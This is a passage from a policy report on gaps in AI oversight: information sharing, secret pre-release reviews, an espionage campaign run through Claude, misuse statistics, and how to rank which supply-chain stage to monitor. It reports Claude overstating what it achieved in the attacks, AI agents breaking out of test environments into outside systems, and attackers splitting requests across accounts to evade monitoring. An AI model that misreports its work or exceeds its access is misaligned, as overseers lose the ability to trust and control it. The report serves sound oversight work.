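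Evaluators also need AI company employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

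### Two proposals for sharing information

In 2023 three leading developers promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that this would not give officials enough warning. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would also send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government policy unit. The reports would contain capability test results and details of the compute used, including FLOP, training time, chips, location and the compute provider, which the EU's Form omits.

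Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why using a model can't replace such a report. A developer may run tests that officials lack the skill to run, a model's answers don't reveal some facts, and officials can receive a report before training has finished. They wanted the first report at least a month before training began, if possible. A developer that planned to start training on 1 January and release the model to partners on 1 July would ideally report by 1 December. Under the American order, the government would get access to the model on 1 June at the earliest, six months later.

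The pilot would have needed only a policy manager and two technical experts. Such a small team would limit leaks but couldn't check many reports thoroughly. Mulani and Whittlestone also worried that developers might run fewer tests for dangerous abilities if they had to report the results. They suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, possibly including protection from liability.

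What a government should pass on to other governments is a separate question. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should give to an international network of similar bodies. She asks whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or threaten national security, and whether the information belongs to a company. This produces three groups:

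- Share by default: standards for testing, software for running tests, definitions of an incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- Decide case by case: detailed testing methods, forecasts, and test results once a model is in use.
- Don't share by default: results before release, early access to models, model weights, and reports of cyberattacks on developers. Close allies might still receive some of these privately.

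Thurnherr's categories are broad, and she marks many risks and benefits as unclear. But her "standards for testing" cover which models to test, and the American order classifies that information. The United States is therefore withholding at least some of the kind of information she would share with other governments by default.

### Secrecy or published rules

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer could train a model to do well on published tests, and an attacker could copy the techniques testers use to draw out dangerous abilities. Thurnherr adds that leaked results might point hostile groups towards research they hadn't considered promising. She also warns that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets too widely, unless the law compels them to continue. This is a particular risk for a voluntary framework.

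Those reasons don't justify hiding the whole procedure. Publishing the number of reviews, for example, would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. De Mooy accepts review before release and some classified testing, but points out that export rules have long included public technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while assessment methods stayed secret. The 12 million TPP ceiling in the November 2026 rule on renting chips works the same way. She wants a similar public screen for models, so that developers can predict before training ends whether a model will need a review. She also asks for written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews.

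Secret rules may also favour large companies. Nolan (2026) reports critics' concern that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the framework published. Stan also notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Those developers especially need clear rules in advance because they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

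Deadlines are harder to design. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power and stated its reasons. If testers found a serious danger just before the deadline, officials would need such a power quickly, and the export regulations may not provide it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Without one, once the deadline passed, officials could ask the developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, and the developer would probably agree because of what happened when Anthropic was suspended.

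## An espionage campaign run through Claude and the record of downstream use

Tests before release can show what a model can do, but not what customers later do with it. To learn that, overseers depend mainly on records kept by whoever runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had been using Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group".

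### What Anthropic saw and whom it told

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. They spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as they found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with authorities the report does not name.

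The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. Anthropic seems to have disclosed it by choice. California's SB 53 was not yet in force and would probably not have required a report anyway.

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The committee cited the company's disclosures and public reporting, so the authorities that Anthropic contacted in September may not have told Congress about the campaign.

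Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath on 17 December. The transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), adds details to the November report. One of Anthropic's automated systems triggered the investigation within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. Anthropic also gave technical indicators to partners, including other frontier developers. These indicators are traces, such as network addresses or file names, that help others look for the same attacker in their own systems.

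### Claims that outsiders could not check

The November report contained no indicators of compromise, and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that it gave defenders nothing they could act on. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as groundless, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that records complaints about AI companies.

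Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but had not wanted to publish them. Sharing them may have helped the recipients defend themselves, but everyone else had only Anthropic's account. SC Media notes that major disclosures of this kind often come with indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies, though victims and agencies can take time to comment.

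The campaign's main claims differ in how far anyone else could confirm them.

| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 30 targets | What the operators asked Claude to do | The organisations Anthropic notified |
| A handful of break-ins | Claude's activity and the later investigation | The victims, from their network logs |
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | Number, speed and pattern of requests | Nobody without Anthropic's logs |
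| Chinese state sponsorship | Network infrastructure, choice of targets, working hours and holidays | Intelligence agencies, perhaps other developers |

The victims' logs are especially important because Claude often exaggerated. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as a discovery. Claude's claim of a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one took place. The report does not name any victim.

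The 80–90% figure is best read as Claude's share of the work that Anthropic could observe or infer, which is probably higher than its share of the whole operation. Anthropic can see human work only when it passes through Claude. If an operator spent a week choosing targets without using Claude, the logs would not include that work. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, whose work it would not see either.

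The November report gave no grounds for blaming China. A month later, Graham said the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. The hours alone prove little, since Singapore and Perth share Beijing's time zone, but the holidays narrow the possibilities. The evidence from the group's network infrastructure may be stronger, but Anthropic has described it only in general terms.

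Anthropic's later reporting is easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes indicators for the operations it describes. One of these operations is a campaign that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence. Microsoft had reported separately on part of that campaign's methods in July, so outsiders can compare the two companies' accounts.

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the September report gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Anthropic says the cases are notable rather than typical. Readers can learn a lot about each operation but can't tell whether there were 50 others or 5,000.

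### The same work by another route

GTG-1002 used accounts with Anthropic, so Anthropic, which detected the campaign, could also read the requests and close the accounts. Customers can reach a model in other ways, and who holds the records depends on which one they use. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Route | Who knows the user's identity | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who sees the effects |
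|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | Developer, if the details are genuine | Developer | Victims |
| Reseller that forwards requests | Reseller | Developer, and reseller if it keeps logs | Victims |
| Copy hosted by a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company if it keeps logs; developer if the contract allows | Victims |
| Deployer with no-retention terms | Deployer | Deployer if it keeps logs | Victims, perhaps deployer |
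| Open-weight model on private machines | The user | The user | Victims |

If the attackers had used Claude through a reseller, Anthropic might have seen the same suspicious requests mixed in with those of thousands of honest customers. It could not have closed the attackers' accounts without the reseller's help, and cutting off the reseller would have cut off all of its customers. Anthropic could also have struggled to tell which requests belonged together. GTG-1002 had already split its work between many accounts so that each part looked harmless.

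When a cloud company hosts a copy of a model, it is unclear who monitors its use. If the cloud company keeps prompts inside its own systems, the developer's investigators may have nothing to search. This matters particularly for Claude because cloud companies resell so much of it.

Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has replied. If the group had used such an account, an automated check could still have flagged a request during processing, but investigators could not have read earlier requests to learn what the group stole. They might still have been able to tell when the group took lunch breaks and holidays, because billing records show when a customer sent requests.

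Even a genuine account's records may identify the wrong person. In one case from the September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to Anthropic, and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The account records would have shown the company as the user.

### Open-weight models leave no central log

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware sends no requests to its developer and has no account that anyone could close. If they rent chips instead, the compute provider may know who pays but will not normally know what the model wrote. The victims of an attack would find evidence of an intrusion, though perhaps none that AI was involved.

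How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. Lawfare reports that attackers can't simply ask them to run fully automated campaigns, but they do speed up experts' work. Anthropic tested some on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks and found that they trailed the best closed models but were often still capable enough to be worrying. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. If it is right, developers' logs will cover a shrinking share of serious misuse, particularly since skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, as Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* observes.

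Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* argues that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models. That is usually true, but Lawfare describes an exception. Researchers at OALABS received a copy of one hacker's working files from a machine he had used to launch attacks. The files showed that he had used both Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. Neither developer could have assembled that record from its own logs. Investigators can't count on getting such files, but seized or abandoned machines may be the best source on how attackers use open-weight models.

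### What a count of banned accounts measures

The largest public dataset on malicious use of Claude covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3% of them, about 560, used AI to write malware. Only 6.5%, about 54, used it for help moving through a network they had already entered.

These are percentages of the accounts Anthropic caught. Suppose 1,000 customers write malware and another 1,000 write fraudulent emails, and the developer catches half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, because their emails look much like ordinary marketing. It will ban 500 malware writers and 100 email writers, and malware will appear to make up 83% of the misuse when the true figure is 50%. The percentages also count accounts rather than people, and one group can use many accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

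Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds misuse through intelligence partners and public sources as well as its own monitoring. The outside leads help it catch cases its software misses, but they make the sample of detected cases harder to interpret, because a ban may reflect what a partner happened to be investigating.

### Studies of ordinary use

Most people use AI for ordinary purposes, which several sources describe. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenAI's own logs. Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Economic Index, whose January 2026 edition covers both its chat service and direct API customers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many developers. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their AI use in its Business Trends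 and Outlook Survey.

| Source | Sample and method | Main finding | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million consumer conversations up to mid-2025, sorted by software | Over 70% of messages had nothing to do with work | Business accounts and API customers |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | 1 million chats and 1 million API records from November 2025, sorted by software | Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of chats and nearly half of API use | Claude sold through cloud companies |
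| Aubakirova and colleagues | Records of over 100 trillion tokens, with a small share of prompts sorted by topic | Programming grew to over half of tokens during 2025 | Customers who deal directly with developers |
| Census Bureau | Questionnaires to a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses | Depends heavily on the wording of the question | Which model a business uses, how much, and what staff do unofficially |

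The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from roughly one in ten to more than one in six. Most of the increase came from the new question, since drafting an accountant's emails with a chatbot may not count as using AI to produce a service under the old one.

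The company studies disagree even more sharply about programming. Chatterji and colleagues found that it made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages, against more than half of tokens on OpenRouter. The users differ, because OpenRouter attracts software developers. The units differ too. Imagine a service that handles 96 everyday messages of 500 tokens each and four programming requests of 20,000 tokens each:

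programming's share of messages = 4 ÷ 100 = 4%

programming's share of tokens = 80,000 ÷ (48,000 + 80,000) ≈ 63%

Both figures describe the same day's work. Message counts better show an overseer how people use AI, while token counts more closely track how much computing that use requires. Neither measures importance, since a short question about a drug dose could matter more than 20,000 tokens of code.

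None of these sources would have revealed GTG-1002. They also can't be added together, because one person may use ChatGPT at home, Claude through an employer's cloud account and OpenRouter for a side project.

### Proposals for reporting use and incidents

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argued in 2024 that governments should connect information about where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. Each kind of information is much less useful alone. A hundred incident reports about medical chatbots would be alarming if a thousand clinics used them, and much less so if a million did.

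A developer could send officials a short quarterly table showing its total use by sales channel and broad purpose, the number of accounts it banned and the reasons. The table should also state what share of its traffic the developer can monitor. If a company banned 1,000 accounts one year and 2,000 the next, officials would need that figure to tell whether misuse had doubled or the company had extended its monitoring from 40% of traffic to 80%. Cloud companies would have to report separately on the model copies they host.

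Developers would first have to agree on categories. If one company counts a student's essay as education and another counts it as writing, officials will mistake the different labels for a difference in use.

Deployers are better placed to report harm. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, deployers of those systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents. The rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but may not cover a company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. A deployer also needs to know which model it is using. At the December hearing, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates proposed that software contracts disclose any AI in a product, including the specific models and their origins.

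The victims of an AI-assisted attack are often not deployers. They could report the times of an intrusion and the network addresses involved, and developers could search their logs for matches. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the July 2026 attack by comparing evidence in much the same way. Graham asked for stronger channels for sharing such information between developers and the government. A 2015 American law, then weeks from expiring, gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about cyber threats.

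### Privacy and commercial secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies paste in contracts and unreleased code. A government that could search those records might use them against critics, and customers who feared this might stop using the services or move to models that nobody monitors. At the hearing on GTG-1002, Representative Delia Ramirez accused the Department of Homeland Security of already using AI to review social media on a scale that could discourage free speech. Sastry and colleagues warn that even monitoring compute could threaten personal privacy and leak commercial information.

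Reporting only totals removes most of the danger, but a total for hospitals in a small state might reveal a single hospital's use. The publisher would have to merge small groups or leave them out.

Sampling reduces how much anyone has to read. If 5% of conversations concern health, a random sample of 10,000 will usually estimate that share to within about 0.4 percentage points. For a service with 100 million conversations, software would examine one in 10,000. But sampling is nearly useless for finding spies. If one conversation in a million belonged to an espionage campaign, that sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

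Developers can also use software to read conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, described by Tamkin and colleagues in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small and shows analysts descriptions of the rest. This protects users from curious staff and from readers of the published results, but the developer may still hold the original text, which a court could order it to hand over. Discarding small groups protects individuals by removing information that appears in only a few conversations, which also hides rare events.

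Collecting statistics on ordinary use and searching for serious misuse therefore require different rules. Totals and samples are enough for the statistics. To find misuse, a developer can have software scan requests and let staff read them only after an alert, as happened with GTG-1002. False alarms would still expose some innocent customers' conversations, so an outside auditor should check how often staff open conversations and how many of those are harmless.

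Time limits on storage are another safeguard, and the GTG-1002 case gives a rough idea of how long they need to be. Anthropic detected the group up to 14 days after its first confirmed attack and investigated for ten more. Keeping logs for 30 days would have preserved records of the earliest attack until the investigation ended, but a seven-day limit could have erased the first week's records before Anthropic detected the group. Investigating a campaign that went unnoticed for months would require longer storage, and every extra month would also preserve the conversations of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

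## What the cases share, and how to choose which stage to monitor first

No overseer has enough staff to watch the whole supply chain closely. The table compares the ten cases by which fact was missing and whether it was unrecorded, unshared or hard to check.

| Case | Stage | Missing fact | Who holds it | Kind of gap | Present duty | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of AI organisations | All, mainly around large developers | Terms, volume and current status of deals | Companies in each deal | Not shared | Stock-market disclosure, for some companies | Readers, for the fifth of links with a second document |
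| Chip estimates | Chips and data centres | How many chips each developer uses, and for what | Chip sellers, compute providers, developers | Not shared | No general duty | Analysts, roughly, from power draw and revenue |
| US rule on renting chips | Compute rental | Who controls a customer, and what it computes | Customer, partly the data centre | Not shared; purpose often not recorded | Customer checks; licence above a ceiling | American officials, with little power abroad |
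| Training-compute reports | Training | Size and timing of large runs | Developer | Not shared | EU notification; no general US federal duty | Compute provider, in part |
| EU documentation | Training, release | Training data and compute | Developer | Not shared; hard to check | Public summary; other documents on request | AI Office, mostly from the developer's own figures |
| Distillation | Adaptation | Which models a new one learned from | Its developer | Not shared; hard to check | EU form, for models the developer modified | Testers, for fine-tuning but rarely for distillation |
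| California's SB 53 | Development, internal use | Near misses and internal risk assessments | Developer | Not shared | Serious incidents; confidential risk summaries | Nobody routinely |
| Hugging Face attack | Testing | What the agents were doing | Developer, in unread logs | Recorded but unnoticed | None for most near misses | Victim, after the attack |
| US access before release | Testing | Test results and criteria for restrictions | Security agencies, developer | Not shared | Voluntary framework | Mainly government testers |
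| GTG-1002 espionage | Downstream use | Who misuses models, and how often | Whoever runs the model | Not shared; often not recorded for open-weight models | No general duty | Victims and other developers, in part |

### What the cases have in common

In most of the cases, a developer or compute provider already has the missing information. This makes the gap easier to close, because sharing a record takes less work than creating one. Ansari notes in his paper on hardware that compute providers already log chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for purposes such as billing and fraud detection. He counts these logs among the few monitoring tools ready to use today. But each provider's logs cover only its own machines, and a developer that owns its chips isn't billed for using them.

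Overseers therefore depend on the companies they oversee. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none has set up an independent technical check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examines one remedy, in which third parties assess companies using information that the companies don't publish.

Reporting duties usually stop at a company's boundary or a country's border. The EU's form has no question about a developer's compute provider, and SB 53 doesn't require cloud companies to report anything. When OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal, neither Californian nor European rules guaranteed that Australia would hear about it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the readiness of governance systems in August 2026 at around 40% for responding to incidents, but only about a quarter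 for reporting incidents and near misses, and under 30% for notifying other countries.

When companies don't share records, outsiders rely on estimates, and some are much more precise than others. Epoch AI's range for SpaceXAI's chips is narrow, but the top of its range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit any of the three usual kinds of gap, because the evidence was already in OpenAI's logs. A duty to keep logs would not have helped unless somebody also read them in time.

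### How the cases differ

Officials can count chips, but they can't tell from rental records or power bills whether a customer wants to design a drug or a weapon. Even recognising AI work from its power use is uncertain. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often this method misclassifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

Some gaps need a law, while others need a better way to measure. A law could require OpenAI to start reporting near misses next month, because its staff could describe them from existing records. But if a developer denies that its student model learned from Claude's answers and keeps the training data abroad, an official would need a reliable test to prove that it did, whatever the law says, and nobody has such a test yet.

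Evidence also lasts for different lengths of time. A chip delivered in 2025 will probably still exist in 2028, so an inspector can still count it then. A prompt may disappear within seconds if the customer has a no-retention contract. Officials who can't yet decide what to monitor could at least require companies to preserve the short-lived records that an investigation is likely to need.

### Ranking by concentration and network position

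One way to choose which stage to monitor first is to look for one where a few companies handle most of the activity, because a few requests for information will then cover most of it. The OECD reports that several layers of the supply chain are highly concentrated.

Cen and colleagues used their map to look for chokepoints. They used an algorithm to sort organisations into communities that share many of the same connections, then counted how many organisations each company deals with outside its own community. A company with many such connections links parts of the industry that otherwise have less contact.

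In compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 outside connections, more than three times as many as AMD, which comes second with 48. No company has a comparable lead in models, where OpenAI has 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. On this measure, an overseer could learn about chips by starting with one company, but would need at least three to learn about models.

The ranking depends on which relationships the researchers count. Nvidia ranks second by total links but fourth, behind Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, when only supply relationships count. A company can be indispensable and still have few customers or little press coverage. TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia and AMD design, but it has just 27 outside connections in hardware.

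How concentrated a stage is also doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. ASML's sales of chipmaking machines would be fairly easy to track, but sales records wouldn't show what an AI agent had done.

### Ranking by the properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Excludable means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.

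Officials can apply the same four tests to other stages. Hosted models do fairly well, because the company running them can count tokens and close accounts. Internal use does badly on detectability, since a developer's research agents can run on the same chips as its customer service. Private use of open-weight models fails nearly every test once people have downloaded copies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that rules based on compute place a low burden on industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and each does so only once or twice a year. That is a good argument for asking about final training runs, but these runs are only part of what developers do with their chips. Most of OpenAI's research compute goes to experiments and other work.

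Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. They also note that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models it runs, so its owner would still have to monitor and report how customers use it.

Falling compute requirements are a bigger problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Take an ability that needs a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. After two years it would need:

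- at the slow rate, 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- at the fast rate, 10²⁶ ÷ 60² ≈ 2.8 × 10²² FLOP

The American rule on renting chips applies above 758 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, that many chips would need about 14 months for the first run and a little over a day for the second. Monitoring large clusters would remain useful for years at the slow rate but would soon miss dangerous models at the fast rate.

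These four properties identify where monitoring is easy, which may not be where it is most needed.

### Ranking by experts' scores

An overseer can instead ask experts to score each option for significance and feasibility, then combine the scores. This brings danger back into the calculation. However, the available surveys rate risks, policies or research topics, so the overseer has to work out which stage of the supply chain each answer concerns.

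*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. Between rounds, participants saw one another's anonymous scores and reasons and could change their own. They rated 24 risks, assuming organisations kept their existing practices and added no further precautions. AI with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 16.6% for competition. An official who ranked risks by the chance of catastrophe would therefore put dangerous capabilities ahead of competition, even though the two tie on average severity.

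The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governance bodies most responsible for reducing them. This supports asking developers for information about harms that happen elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used two scores. They asked 53 experts about technical research topics and multiplied each topic's average score for importance by its average for tractability, with each score out of 5. The top topic, how abilities emerge as models grow, scored:

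5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25

Only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the total would have been 19.8 and the topic would have dropped to third. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 with nine raters for each question, so its high rank is somewhat better supported.

Survey results also depend on how terms are defined. O'Brien and colleagues called a topic tractable if spending $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. Eight topics, including supply-chain security, scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. They might have ranked near the top if the definition had used $100 million over five years.

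*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) comes closest to ranking the stages of the supply chain directly. It asked European experts which stages of AI's life cycle the EU should prioritise, and infrastructure and computing power ranked as a key lever. But the panel was small, and the percentages and total score for one question imply only 19 answers.

Feasibility scores have similar weaknesses. Kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the Ansari ratings on inference that a second person checked, kappa was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement, but 0.53 when they did not. So officials shouldn't treat a one-point difference between two options as meaningful.

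### Ranking by the value of information

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves decisions. If officials would act the same way whatever a report contained, the report has no value for that decision. Otherwise, its value is the expected loss they avoid by acting on it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Problems at Stage A are rare but very severe, while those at Stage B are more frequent and less severe. The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases in which the signal goes off.

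| | Stage A | Stage B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious problem | 2% | 10% |
| Loss if officials ignore it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Loss if they act | 200 | 60 |
| Cost of acting | 30 | 5 |
| Share of problems the signal catches | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |

Without a signal, officials can expect to lose less by ignoring Stage A (2% × 1,000 = 20) than by always taking precautions (30 + 2% × 200 = 34).

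With the signal, they act only when it goes off. They then face three costs:

- **Responding to alarms.** The signal goes off in 1.6% of cases because of a real problem and in 9.8% by mistake. Responding costs 11.4% × 30 = 3.4.
- **Problems they catch.** These still cause some damage: 1.6% × 200 = 3.2.
- **Problems they miss.** These cause the full loss: 0.4% × 1,000 = 4.0.

The total is 10.6, so the information is worth 20 − 10.6 = 9.4, even though about six in seven alarms are false. By the same calculation, information about Stage B reduces the expected loss from 10 to 7.1, so it is worth 2.9.

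Suppose monitoring costs 5 for Stage A and 1 for Stage B.

| | Stage A | Stage B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Cost of monitoring | 5 | 1 |
| Net value | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Value per unit spent | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Officials who can fund only one scheme should choose A, because it has the higher net value. But officials with a budget of 5 and five separate stages like B could monitor all five, for a net value of 9.6. Value per unit spent is the better guide when officials are choosing among many small schemes on a fixed budget.

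The ranking is fragile. In the next table, only the chance of a serious problem at Stage A is different.

| Chance at Stage A | Value of information | Net value | Value per unit spent | Which stage leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 | −1.8 | 0.6 | B on both measures |
| 2% | 9.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | A on net value, B per unit |
| 3% | 15.6 | 10.6 | 3.1 | A on both measures |
| 10% | 8.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 | A on net value, B per unit |
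| 20% | 0 | −5.0 | 0 | B on both measures |

The value rises and then falls because, once the chance of a problem passes 3.75%, officials would do better to take precautions without waiting for a signal. At 20%, they should take precautions even if no signal comes, so the signal can't change their decision.

Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for Saeri and colleagues' figure on dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and it covers only uncertainty about the panel's average. An easier question for officials is how likely a problem must be for monitoring to be worthwhile. At Stage A, the probability must be between about 1.3% and 12%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it falls within that range.

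The method also assumes that someone acts on the signal, but OpenAI's alert in June, for example, prevented nothing. The calculation also leaves out how companies respond to being watched. They may behave more carefully, which makes monitoring worth more than calculated, or hide the activity, which makes it worth less.

Another difficulty is that officials may need to monitor a stage before they can estimate how often problems occur there. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the first goal of regulation should therefore be to produce evidence. A cheap six-month trial could give officials better evidence for deciding later on a permanent scheme.

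### Which stages to monitor first

The next table applies the four methods to the real supply chain. Its ratings are judgements based on the ten cases, because nobody has measured the inputs that a proper value-of-information calculation needs.

| Stage | Concentration | Properties of compute | Significance and feasibility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use and testing | High | Low | High | High |
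| Compute rental | High | High | High | Medium |
| Chips and data centres | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training runs | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Use of hosted models | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Adaptation and provenance | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Private use of open-weight models | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Adapting models and running open-weight ones rank lowest under every method. Many people do these things, they leave few records, and officials often could not act on what they found. Reports from victims are likely to be more useful here than duties on developers. The low ranking doesn't mean that open-weight models are safe.

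The methods differ on which stage to monitor first. Concentration and the properties of compute point to chips and compute rental, whereas experts' scores and the value of information point to internal use.

Internal use and testing at the largest developers seems the best stage to monitor first. A failure there can harm outsiders within days, as happened to Hugging Face, while pausing a test does little harm by comparison. Few rules currently require developers to report near misses, so most of the information would be new. Developers could start by reporting escapes from test environments within 72 hours.

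Chan and colleagues single out four of their 14 metrics as promising for confidential reports to governments: compute by purpose, compute's share of research spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI subverted research. Compute by purpose is the best one to start with because outsiders can check the total compute.

American lawmakers have proposed some of this in two bills that IFP describes, both introduced in the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses only internally, including one that shows without being prompted that it can substantially speed up AI research.

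Officials should monitor compute rental second, using a monthly total of chip-hours for each very large customer. This would be cheap and would help them check what developers report. Suppose a developer that rents all its chips reports using 1 million H100-equivalents, but its providers together billed it for 1.4 million. Officials could then ask about the other 400,000. They would need a separate check for companies that own their chips, such as comparing declared chips with power use.

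Training runs could come third, because the first two sources would already provide part of the information. Quarterly totals for hosted models would follow, as they need agreed categories and separate reports from resellers and will take longer to set up.

### Who would dispute the order

Supporters of compute monitoring could argue that chips should come first because they are easier to verify. A large data centre is hard to hide, whereas a developer can describe an internal incident vaguely. Delay may also be harmful. Ansari's hardware paper cites an estimate that meters built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. This long lead time is a strong reason to fund the research now, but a weaker reason to postpone incident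 reports, which don't need new hardware.

People who work on current harms might start with downstream use, where users already lose money or get bad medical advice. Downstream use resembles Stage B, with frequent problems and smaller losses. The argument for starting there would be stronger for a consumer agency with a small budget than for an agency responsible for preventing catastrophes.

Developers would probably object most to the first priority, because their internal records contain trade secrets and can expose the companies to lawsuits. IFP prefers policies that impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. A reporting rule for escapes from test environments fits that preference, since a company with few escapes would have few reports to write.

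The ranking may also reflect recent news. The Hugging Face attack was vivid and produced unusually detailed reports, while an undetected cluster of smuggled chips would produce none. An assessment written just after the Supermicro indictment might have ranked chips first.

The right order also depends on who is monitoring. Malaysia's trade ministry can require data centres to declare their chips but would struggle to obtain OpenAI's internal logs, so it has good reason to start with chips. A copyright authority would start with training data, even though that hardly affects this ranking. An official who can't act on information about a stage should either give that stage low priority, however dangerous it is, or first seek the power to act.
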